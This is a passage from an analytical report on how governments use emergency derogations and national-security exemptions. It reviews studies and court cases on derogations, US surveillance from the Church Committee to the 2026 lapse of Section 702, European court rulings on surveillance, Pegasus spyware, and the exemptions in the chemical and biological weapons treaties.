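The study shows which governments file derogation notices, but it does not measure how governments treated people during the emergency, and it infers their motives from the pattern of filings. Strong courts may push governments to derogate, or a political culture that respects legal forms may produce both strong courts and derogation notices. The data also record only whether courts had the power to review the executive, not whether judges were willing to use it.

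Voters don't always restrain governments either. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in 2022 and has since jailed more than 77,000 suspected gang members, many of them on unverified tip-offs, according to the International Law Association. The crackdown's popularity was a major factor in President Nayib Bukele's re-election in 2024.

### Do violations rise during a derogation?

In *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, Neumayer (2013) tested whether governments violated more rights while a derogation from the UN covenant was in force. In a global sample from 1981 to 2008, autocracies increased their violations of both derogable and non-derogable rights. Anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features, increased some violations of both kinds. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the covenant fails to protect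 non-derogable rights in the countries that most need the protection.

This is good evidence that a list of rights governments may never suspend does not restrain an autocrat by itself. It is much weaker evidence that derogating causes abuse, because governments derogate during wars, coups and uprisings, when repression tends to rise whether or not they notify the UN. A statistically insignificant change in democracies also does not prove that nothing changed, since national scores could easily miss a few dozen wrongful detentions.

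*An Umbrella With Holes* (Richards and Clay, 2012) studied declared emergencies, which are far more common than notified ones. It covered seven rights in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004. According to *Pandemic Pass?*, the study found that states' respect for derogable and non-derogable rights did not differ meaningfully during declared emergencies.

COVID-19 allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat at once and only some derogated. *Pandemic Pass?* followed 139 countries for 69 weeks, from March 2020 to June 2021, and compared states that had a derogation from the UN covenant in force with those that did not. The clearest difference was in time limits. Derogating states had an 86 to 89 per cent probability of setting proper end dates for their measures, compared with 66 per cent for the others. They were also more willing to use the powers they had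 announced, and were, for example, 25 to 39 percentage points more likely to restrict movement within the country.

The study's evidence on abuse is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract states that derogating states did not violate non-derogable rights, but the analysis found no measurable difference on this point between states that derogated and states that did not. Derogating states were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have no discriminatory measures, but this gap had disappeared by June 2021. There were even signs of more abusive enforcement in derogating states. One explanation is that the ministers who file a notice do not control the police officers who enforce a curfew. Another is that a notice attracts monitors, who then find abuses that would go unrecorded elsewhere. The study's favourable conclusion about derogation therefore depends mostly on its results on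 time limits.

In *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024) found that countries where democracy was in decline were more likely than others to derogate. Among these countries, those that derogated were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies than those that did not. The finding is encouraging but partly circular, because the index used to identify declining democracies is built from violations of democratic standards during the pandemic, including several kinds of rights violation, and so overlaps with the abusive policies it is used to predict.

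None of the pandemic studies shows that giving notice made a government behave better. *Pandemic Pass?* describes its results as not causal. A government that already intends to lift its lockdown in six weeks loses little by telling the UN so, and its notice then reflects restraint it had already chosen.

Comstock found, in more than 70,000 daily observations of individual countries, that derogations increased with the number of World Health Organization statements and with global deaths, but generally not with the severity of the outbreak at home. A state's past derogations and its legal tradition also mattered. The states that gave notice therefore differed from the rest in ways that had little to do with the danger they faced, and these differences could also explain why they set more end dates.

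### What judges accepted and what they struck down

Five well-known cases can show what a review does to a particular emergency power, which the statistics cannot. The cases are too few and too unusual to show how often review succeeds.

Greece was the first of these cases and the one in which the government lost most completely. On 21 April 1967 army officers seized power, cancelled an election and suspended constitutional rights. They notified the Council of Europe that they were derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights, and later cited the danger of a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands filed complaints against Greece. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the court, reported in November 1969 that there had been no emergency. An emergency had to be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation,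 threaten the organised life of the community and be too great for ordinary powers to handle. The Commission found that strikes and street disorder did not meet that standard.

The commission also found that the Athens security police had tortured political prisoners, which would have been illegal even in a real emergency. The ruling took away the officers' legal excuse but did not remove them from power. Greece announced in December 1969 that it was leaving the Council of Europe, and it returned only in 1974, after the regime had collapsed. *Protecting Human Rights During Emergencies* (Criddle 2014) argues that international tribunals should generally defer to derogating states, except where the authorities seem unwilling to act as impartial trustees for their people. The exception clearly covers the Greek junta, which had just cancelled an election.

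Few governments have lost on this ground since, though one did in the Yerevan case described earlier. Judges usually accept that an emergency exists and then ask whether it required the particular measure. Helfer notes that in *Marshall v. United Kingdom* (2001) the European court even upheld detention without judicial review under a ten-year-old derogation. Some national emergencies have lasted far longer. The International Law Association lists Ireland's, which lasted almost 56 years and ended in 1995; Syria's, from 1963 to 2011; and Israel's, which has continued since 1948.

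*Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) shows the European court's usual approach. During its conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), Türkiye derogated for its south-eastern provinces in 1990, and by May 1992 it had narrowed the derogation to the right to liberty. The law there let police hold some suspects for up to 30 days before a judge saw them. In November 1992 police arrested Zeki Aksoy, held him for at least 14 days and hung him by his arms, which paralysed his hands. The court agreed that PKK violence had created an emergency, but not that the emergency required holding him for two weeks without access to a judge, lawyer, doctor or relatives. It also held that his treatment was torture, which the derogation could not cover.

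Three years earlier, in the Brannigan case, the same court had accepted detention for up to seven days in Northern Ireland. Suspects there could ask a court to examine whether their detention was lawful, and had an enforceable right to see a solicitor after 48 hours. The two rulings differed partly because of the length of detention and partly because a court or solicitor in Northern Ireland could find out what was happening to a detainee. In 1997 Türkiye cut the maximum detention in the emergency provinces to ten days. An unknown gunman had killed Aksoy in 1994, while his case was pending.

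National courts can act sooner than international ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty so that it could indefinitely detain foreigners whom the Home Secretary suspected of terrorism but could not deport, typically because they might face torture in their own countries. The Home Secretary, David Blunkett, told the public that if he got it wrong, his head was on the block. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite this remark as evidence that democratic governments derogate with voters in mind. A special tribunal reviewed the detentions, partly on evidence kept secret from the detainees.

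In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, quashed the derogation order by eight votes to one. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. The others in the majority deferred to the government on that point but found the detention power disproportionate and discriminatory. The government managed the same threat from some British citizens without locking them up, so it was hard to argue that the emergency strictly required detaining foreigners. The ruling could not by itself free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power with control orders, which imposed curfews and electronic tags and could also apply to citizens. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European court also accepted that there was an emergency and rejected the detentions.

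The detention power had lasted a little over three years. Judicial review ended it but also led to a milder power that covered more people. That is probably an improvement, because a government has a stronger reason to keep its emergency powers moderate when it must apply them to its own voters.

France's emergency began on the night of 13 November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. Officials could order searches without a judge's warrant and confine people to their home area, and the police carried out more than 4,000 searches. France notified the Council of Europe within two weeks. Stable democracies file more informative notices on average, as the statistical evidence shows, but France said only that some measures "may" involve a derogation and did not name the rights affected.

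Within weeks, the interior minister used the powers against people with no link to the attacks. Before the UN climate conference in Paris that December, he placed some climate activists under house arrest. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the orders on the ground that police were needed against terrorists and could not be spared to control violent protests. This argument has some force because police numbers are limited, but it would justify almost any restriction that saves police time. The activists also lost their liberty because of a danger they had not created.

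Other French challenges succeeded against single powers. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, struck down the power to copy computer data during searches, and in June 2017 it struck down a broad power to ban people from an area. No court ended the emergency itself. It ended after Parliament passed a law in October 2017 that put modified versions of the main powers into ordinary counter-terrorism law. The law added a real safeguard by requiring a judge's approval for searches, but it also let the government use the powers without declaring an emergency.

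Türkiye's emergency after the attempted coup of July 2016 also lasted two years, but its measures were on a much larger scale. The International Law Association reports that the government issued 32 emergency decrees, dismissed 125,678 people from public service, and closed more than 4,000 foundations, universities, media outlets and other institutions. One decree let police hold suspects for up to 30 days without judicial review, about twice as long as the detention the European court had condemned in Aksoy's case. The government shortened this limit in January 2017.

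There was little doubt that Turkey's coup attempt was an emergency. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, accepted that the declaration of a state of emergency appeared to meet European standards. But it found that the government then went beyond what the Turkish constitution and international law allowed. In *Şahin Alpay v. Turkey* and *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights also accepted that there was an emergency, but ruled that the detention of the two journalists was unlawful.

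Domestic review was much weaker in Turkey than in Britain. In October 2016 the Turkish Constitutional Court decided that it had no power to review emergency decrees. It ruled in favour of Alpay and Altan in January 2018, but lower courts refused to release them. In 2017 the government created a commission for the dismissed officials, which received about 127,000 applications and accepted roughly one in seven. By the time the emergency ended in July 2018, its decrees had made about 1,000 permanent changes to national laws. A law passed later that month allowed further dismissals for three years.

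Judges have good reasons to focus on individual measures rather than on whether an emergency exists. They know less than the government about the danger, and if they wrongly ruled that there was no emergency, the government would lose all its emergency powers at once. A ruling on one measure carries less risk and needs less secret information. For example, a court can see that a prisoner has not met a lawyer for two weeks without knowing the PKK's plans. The drawback is that a government can lose many such cases and still keep its state of emergency.

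### The emergencies that nobody reported

All five governments notified the Council of Europe, so each derogation could be challenged. Most governments do not give notice, even though it is the easiest condition to meet. According to Helfer, 12 of the 24 parties to the American Convention (50 per cent) had suspended guarantees by early May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown. So had 10 of the 47 parties to the European Convention (21 per cent), but only 14 of the 173 parties to the UN covenant (8 per cent). All but two of those 14 had also derogated from a regional treaty. The International Law Association suggests that some states take their regional obligations more seriously than their UN ones.

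A missing notice is not always a breach. The ordinary limitation clauses on movement and assembly allow restrictions for public health, so a government could lawfully impose a short lockdown without derogating. The Nordic states, which are usually active in human rights law, filed no derogations from the covenant over COVID-19. But an outsider cannot tell governments that stayed within the ordinary limits from those that exceeded them without filing a notice.

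Some governments may not think to give notice that they are derogating from a treaty. According to the International Law Association, 166 of 180 national constitutions had emergency provisions in 2021. Yet Helfer found only one, Armenia's, that mentions derogation from treaties, and he calls a law in the Dominican Republic a rare example of a domestic rule that requires it. In most countries, then, officials can follow every step of the national emergency procedure without learning that they must also send notice abroad.

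Other governments have a motive not to declare an emergency. During the Second Chechen War, from 1999 to 2009, Russia neither declared one nor derogated from the European Convention. It called the war a counter-terrorism operation. The International Law Association thinks that Russia probably did not want to admit that there was an armed conflict, because the laws of war would then have applied. Because Russia had not derogated, the European court judged it by the ordinary peacetime rules in *Isayeva, Yusupova and Bazayeva v. Russia* (2005), a case about an air attack on a convoy of civilians, and found that it had violated the right to life.

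A state that does not give notice of a derogation must in theory meet the full standard of the treaty, but in practice that standard is often easier to meet. The International Law Association observes that human rights bodies take the actual circumstances into account when they assess proportionality, even without a formal derogation. A government that gives no notice can therefore get some of the flexibility of a derogation without the scrutiny that a notice invites. Many of the notices that states do give arrive weeks or months late, and of the 22 states that derogated from the UN covenant over COVID-19, only 15 described the measures they had taken.

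Governments can also keep using emergency powers after a properly declared emergency ends. The International Law Association considers moving such powers into ordinary law an undeclared emergency, and France's 2017 law at least resembles this, despite its added safeguards. Sometimes governments don't even need a new law. Nigeria declared an emergency in three north-eastern states in 2013, during its war with the Islamist group Boko Haram, and the legislature failed to renew it in late 2014. The US State Department reported that the lapse had "little to no effect on day-to-day operations" there.

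## What happened when intelligence agencies escaped ordinary privacy rules?

A government that derogates from a human rights treaty is supposed to announce it, but intelligence agencies have usually escaped privacy rules without any announcement, and the people they watch seldom find out. The fullest public record comes from the United States, where committees, courts and leakers have repeatedly exposed secret programmes.

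### The United States before 1978

American police need a judge's warrant to tap a telephone. When Congress wrote that rule into law in 1968, it added that the law did not limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign attack or the overthrow of the government. Presidents had ordered taps without warrants for decades, and the clause left them free to continue. The Nixon administration relied on it to tap domestic radicals as well as foreign spies. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled, without dissent, that the government needed a warrant to tap a purely domestic group, but it did not decide whether the same was true for foreign powers and their agents.

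In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, and the Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee read the agencies' own files and reported in 1976 that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for about 25 years, looking for communist influence, although a report from the first year had found that the group was avoiding communists. The FBI had also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

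The committee found that administrations from Roosevelt's to Nixon's had accepted political intelligence from the agencies and sometimes asked for it, so it did not blame rogue agents for all of this. It chose its case studies for their seriousness, so they are not a representative sample, but they show how long a programme can last when no outsider reviews it. The NSA received the telegrams for almost thirty years and stopped only in 1975, after Congress had begun to investigate.

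Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the Act's ordinary procedure, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government, so the agencies kept their secrecy but had to persuade a judge. Most of the NSA's collection abroad stayed outside the Act, and a 1981 presidential order governs it without any court involvement.

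### Warrantless collection after 2001

FISA already let the attorney general start surveillance in an emergency and ask the court afterwards, and it let the government conduct surveillance without court orders for fifteen days after a declaration of war. In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush nevertheless authorised the NSA to bypass the court. The agency could collect calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it believed that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The administration argued that the FISA procedure was too slow and that the president's war powers overrode it.

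Very few officials knew of the programme. In March 2004 the acting attorney general refused to certify that it was lawful, and Bush changed part of it only after senior officials threatened to resign. The New York Times held its story on the programme for about a year at the White House's request before publishing it in December 2005. Congress then moved a modified version of the programme into ordinary law, roughly as France would do with its emergency powers in 2017. The 2008 statute restored a role for the FISA court, but it also gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA.

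A second programme had a weak legal basis from 2006. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The FISA court secretly accepted that this covered the records of nearly all American telephone calls (the numbers, times and durations, but not the words). NSA analysts could search the records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the agency admitted to the court that it had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard.

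The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme. Several FISA court judges had approved it after hearing only the government, so a secret court is a weaker check than an ordinary one.

Congress ended the bulk collection that June. It left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA ask for specific ones. The NSA abandoned this narrower system in early 2019, after companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The power had a *sunset clause*, which ends a power on a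 set date unless the legislature renews it, and Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

### Searching for Americans under Section 702

The most important part of the 2008 statute was Section 702, which exempts the agencies from FISA's individual court orders when the target is a foreigner outside the United States. The FISA court instead approves the agencies' general procedures once a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans, but they can collect Americans' communications with targets. If an engineer in Chicago emails a targeted supplier in Dubai, the agencies may keep the email, and an FBI analyst with access to it may later find it by searching for the engineer's name. The analyst needs no warrant for that search, although the FBI would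 normally need one to get the same email from the engineer's own account in a criminal case.

An FBI analyst needs a specific reason to expect that a search will find foreign intelligence. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that audits found few problems in the early years, but more and more searches without a proper reason from about 2016. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Improper searches continued in 2020 and 2021. Analysts looked up people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

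From 2018, Congress also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches that sought only evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, and the Justice Department reported several breaches. When the department told the court that the FBI had gone three months without searching for an American solely to find evidence of a crime, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

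Much of the trouble came from software. The FBI's systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless the analyst opted out, so some analysts did not know they were searching it. A batch tool let them run thousands of names on one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2021 the FBI reversed the default and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American's information, ordered the Justice Department to audit all of these searches, and banned most searches that sought only evidence of a crime.

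| Twelve months to November | Official count of FBI searches for Americans' data | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Before the main reforms |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Batch searches in one investigation of foreign cyber-attacks caused most of the rise |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with the new software default and batch approvals |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers' approval extended to all batches in September |
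| 2024 | 5,518 | New statute from April; omits searches through an unrecorded filter |
| 2025 | 7,413 | May omit searches through similar filters |

The FBI has also changed how it counts searches, and now counts each search term once, however often analysts use it. Before it removed the duplicates, the totals were 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia entry. Batch searches raise the count, because if one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Labelling errors lowered the 2021 count, as analysts mislabelled more than 60,000 searches that year, mostly by marking Americans as foreigners.

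None of this comes close to explaining the fall. Even if 2021 is left out because of the cyber investigation, the count fell to about a seventh of its 2020 level by 2022, before Congress had acted. No one has formally studied the causes, but the timing suggests that changing the default and requiring a lawyer's signature contributed a great deal. The percentages in public debate depend on the starting year. The agencies' fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* cites a 94 per cent drop since 2022, while the oversight board's staff cite about 87 per cent, which matches the change since 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls the 2025 rise slight, although it was about a third.

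The last two figures in the table are also incomplete, perhaps badly. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that a filter in the FBI's main database let analysts pick individuals from a list of people who had been in contact with a target. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it kept no record and required no reason or approval. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, treats this largely as a question of definition, since the filter only narrowed results the analyst had already retrieved. The Justice Department thought most of these searches would probably have been proper, but it could not check without records. It had the FBI turn off the filter in early 2025 and later allowed it back with logging.

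In March 2026 the FISA court objected to filtering tools at more than one agency. The ruling is still secret, and the public knows of it only because the New York Times reported it (The American Prospect, 2026). The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, concludes that the official counts for 2025 are incomplete for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. That is a reasonable reading of the press reports, but nobody outside government can check it until the court's opinion is released.

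### What Congress did in 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Section 702 has had a sunset clause from the start and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend it. The power was due to lapse on 20 April 2026, and the Trump administration wanted to extend it for 18 months with no changes. According to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, members of both parties resisted, and Congress agreed to extend it by only ten days.

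On 29 April the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about its searches for Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day, with no lasting agreement between the chambers, Congress passed another extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

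In early June, a procedural vote on extending the surveillance program failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* that a further short extension failed in the House on 11 June by 198 votes to 218. Thomas Massie, one of the 19 Republicans who voted against it, said that his party's support depended on a warrant requirement for searches about US citizens. Another reason for the opposition was distrust of the people who would hold the power. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and the Senate's Republican leader said that the country did not need a "weaponized" director (McDaniel, NPR, 2026).

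Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing court orders stay valid until they expire, and that companies must keep complying with them. The FISA court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can probably continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target. This transition rule spares the agencies a sudden loss of intelligence while Congress argues, but it also means that the sunset date, meant to force a decision, had no immediate effect on surveillance.

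A lapse in the statute may not end the power either. On 6 June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Depending on what it covered, such an order could return part of the programme to its position in 2001, when it had no statutory basis.

After the midterm elections, supporters of renewing Section 702 tried to act before the new Congress arrived. They included two leading Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill and says the incoming Democratic majority would probably have demanded reforms. More than 25 civil society groups objected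 to the plan. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had still not restored Section 702 by 4 December. It adds that the proposed warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so searches about foreigners would continue without a warrant.

### The Strasbourg court and secret surveillance

The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence, deals with it through a limitation clause. Spy agencies therefore remain bound by the convention, which protects people regardless of nationality, and governments have to defend their surveillance laws before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

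In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities secretly open mail and tap telephones. None could prove that he had been spied on, but the court heard the case because secrecy would otherwise defeat every complaint. It accepted that democracies sometimes need secret surveillance, but warned of "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it". The court ruled for Germany, saying that supervision by a judge was desirable in principle but that a parliamentary board and an independent commission were sufficient.

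Later judgments spelled out what a surveillance law must contain. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the court required a law to say which offences and which people could lead to interception, how long interception could last, how officials must handle and share the material, and when they must destroy it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), Russian law required a judge's approval, but the court did not consider this enough. The security service had equipment that connected it directly to telephone networks, and it did not have to show the approval to the companies. The court found a violation without proof that the service had listened to Zakharov. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it ruled against a system in which the justice minister approved anti-terrorist surveillance with no independent check.

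*Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021) dealt with the programmes that Snowden had exposed. The British interception agency, GCHQ, copied large amounts of traffic from internet cables and then searched it. The court held that bulk interception is not in itself a breach of the convention. It did require safeguards from start to finish:

- A body independent of the government must approve the interception at the outset.
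- The application must describe the types of search term that analysts will use, and a search for a named person needs prior internal approval.
- An independent authority must supervise the operation, and people must be able to complain afterwards to a body that can review it.

The court ruled against Britain because a minister approved the warrants and the rules on search terms were too weak. It also found that the law gave journalists' confidential material too little protection. On the same day, in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the court ruled against Sweden, partly because Swedish law did not require officials to consider privacy before sending intercepted material abroad.

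The court has since widened this protection. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), it held that people living abroad could complain about interception in Britain. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it rejected a demand that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt messages, because this would have weakened encryption for every user. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), it found that Polish surveillance law lacked adequate supervision and remedies.

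The European Court of Human Rights leaves states a good deal of freedom. They may choose bulk interception over targeted methods, and they need not tell people about past surveillance if anyone who suspects it can complain to an independent body. In the Big Brother Watch case, the court also accepted Britain's rules on obtaining intelligence from the NSA. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the ruling had opened the way to a European "Big Brother". His worry has some basis, because the court examined how governments should run mass interception with little attention to whether they needed it.

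The Strasbourg court is also slow. The British complainants applied in 2013 and won in 2021. By then Parliament had replaced the law they had challenged with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which an independent judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant. The new law followed the Snowden disclosures and several British reviews, so the case can explain only part of the change, though the prospect of losing probably helped.

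### The EU court and private companies

The EU's Court of Justice had a harder problem, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. It addressed this in two linked judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British orders that made telecommunications companies hand customers' data to the security agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such data in case the authorities later wanted it.

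The court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. Ordinary crime, even when serious, and a general risk of unrest fall below this threshold.

The court ruled that EU law applies to national security measures that work through companies, rejecting the governments' argument that all national security measures fell outside it. If France orders a telephone company to store every customer's call records for a year, the company is processing personal data, and EU privacy law regulates how companies do that. The EU's directive on electronic privacy also lists conditions under which states may restrict confidentiality for national security, and those conditions would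 be pointless if the directive covered no security measures. But if an agency taps a cable with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a company, the directive does not apply, and the person affected must rely on national law and the European Convention.

The court thus turned part of a scope exclusion into something like a limitation clause. It ruled out the bulk handover in the British case, but it allowed governments to make companies store everyone's data temporarily if the country faced a serious threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body could review the order. It also allowed France to run automated analysis of communications data under similar conditions, an early ruling on a question that AI has made more pressing.

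France made full use of the exception. Its government first asked the Council of State to disregard the ruling, arguing that the EU court had exceeded its powers. The Council declined in April 2021, but it found the terrorist threat serious enough to justify general storage if the government reassessed the threat regularly. The prime minister then ordered companies to keep the data for a year, and renewed the order when the year was up. Through such renewals a temporary power can last indefinitely, much like some of the long emergencies under human rights treaties. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the Belgian law, and the legislature wrote a narrower one. Britain had left the EU by then. Other governments tried to change the law through the proposal on electronic privacy whose wording later appeared in the AI Act.

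The EU court has also put pressure on the United States. It has no authority over the NSA, but it can interrupt data transfers that American companies need. In July 2020 it struck down an agreement on transferring personal data across the Atlantic, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against surveillance under Section 702. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that set up a complaints procedure for people in approved countries.

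### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it sells only to governments, for fighting terrorism and serious crime. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that NSO's clients had apparently selected journalists, lawyers and politicians as possible targets. The European Parliament opened an inquiry in 2022, and NSO told the inquiry that 14 EU governments had bought Pegasus.

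The clearest case was in Poland. The Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition senator, 33 times in 2019. He was running his party's campaign in that year's parliamentary election, and state television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. After a change of government, Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total probably includes genuine suspects, so it doesn't measure how often the spyware was abused.

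In Hungary the targets included investigative journalists. The national data protection authority investigated and announced in January 2022 that it had found no unlawful use. It may well have been right about Hungarian law, which still let the justice minister alone approve national security surveillance, six years after the Strasbourg court condemned that system. If a national security exemption is wide enough, spying on reporters can pass a domestic legal review.

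Spain is a more mixed case. The Citizen Lab reported that spyware had targeted at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement. The head of Spanish intelligence told a closed parliamentary committee that her agency had monitored 18 of them, each with a judge's approval. After an illegal referendum in 2017, the state had some reason to watch the movement's leaders. Nobody has officially explained the other cases.

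Several governments cited national security when they refused to give the inquiry useful answers, and the European Parliament could not compel them. In June 2023 Parliament called for a common EU definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. A year later the EU adopted a media freedom law that restricts the use of spyware against journalists. France and other governments had wanted the law to include an express national security exemption, but the final text has a vaguer assurance that it respects the member states' responsibilities under the treaties.

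### The agencies' defence

The agencies argue that their programmes save lives and that most violations are honest mistakes. Both claims have official support, though not for every programme.

Reviewers with access to secret files have found some surveillance powers more useful than others. In 2014 the US oversight board found that Section 702 had contributed to more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism, and that in about 30 cases it had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. In Britain, David Anderson, the former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined about 60 case studies in 2016 and found a proven operational case for three of the four bulk powers under review. By contrast, the US board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which bulk telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism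 investigation.

The agencies had defended that programme with equal confidence. In 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the programmes Snowden exposed had helped to disrupt 54 plots. That October he conceded to the Senate that the telephone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two. The warnings of 2026 need the same scrutiny. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security". Given the board's findings, they are probably right that the power is valuable. That does not settle the dispute over warrants, because the law could let an agency collect a foreigner's emails without a warrant but require one to search them for information about an American.

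The claim about honest mistakes is also well supported for recent American practice. An internal NSA audit leaked by Snowden counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules in the year to March 2012, most of them unintended. The agency's inspector general knew of only 12 cases of deliberate misuse in the decade to 2013, several of them by employees who spied on partners or former partners. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that most of the FBI's improper searches in the year after the 2024 reforms were administrative errors such as typing mistakes, but it relied on the department's own auditors and did not re-examine individual searches. The oversight board's staff reported in April 2026 that the agencies followed the rules when choosing foreign targets more than 99.8 per cent of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil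 liberties effects* (2026).

The defence does not fit the Church Committee's cases or the hacking of Brejza's phone, which could not have been accidental. In both, officials spied on political opponents under rules that let them avoid any effective independent check. Auditors found the FBI's later violations by reading its records, and the inspector general credits that oversight for the reforms that followed.

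Oversight may also discourage necessary searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that analysts now run too few searches and could miss a threat. Staff speak of "FISA jail" for colleagues who break the rules, and some blame the long approval forms for the decline. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so, and the inspector general did not investigate why the number of searches had fallen.

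## How were exemptions in chemical and biological weapons treaties used?

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons exempt purposes, whereas surveillance laws tend to exempt agencies. Under both treaties, a state may keep a dangerous material for a permitted purpose but not for a weapon. They define this exemption in much the same way, but their histories are very different. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors watched the destruction of every stockpile that a member declared.

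| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Permitted purposes | Medical, protective and other peaceful purposes | Peaceful purposes, protection against chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement |
| Limit on the exemption | Types and quantities must have a justification | Types and quantities must be consistent with the purpose |
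| Reports from members | None in the treaty; annual reports agreed later, which many members do not file | Stockpiles, weapons plants and much of the chemical industry |
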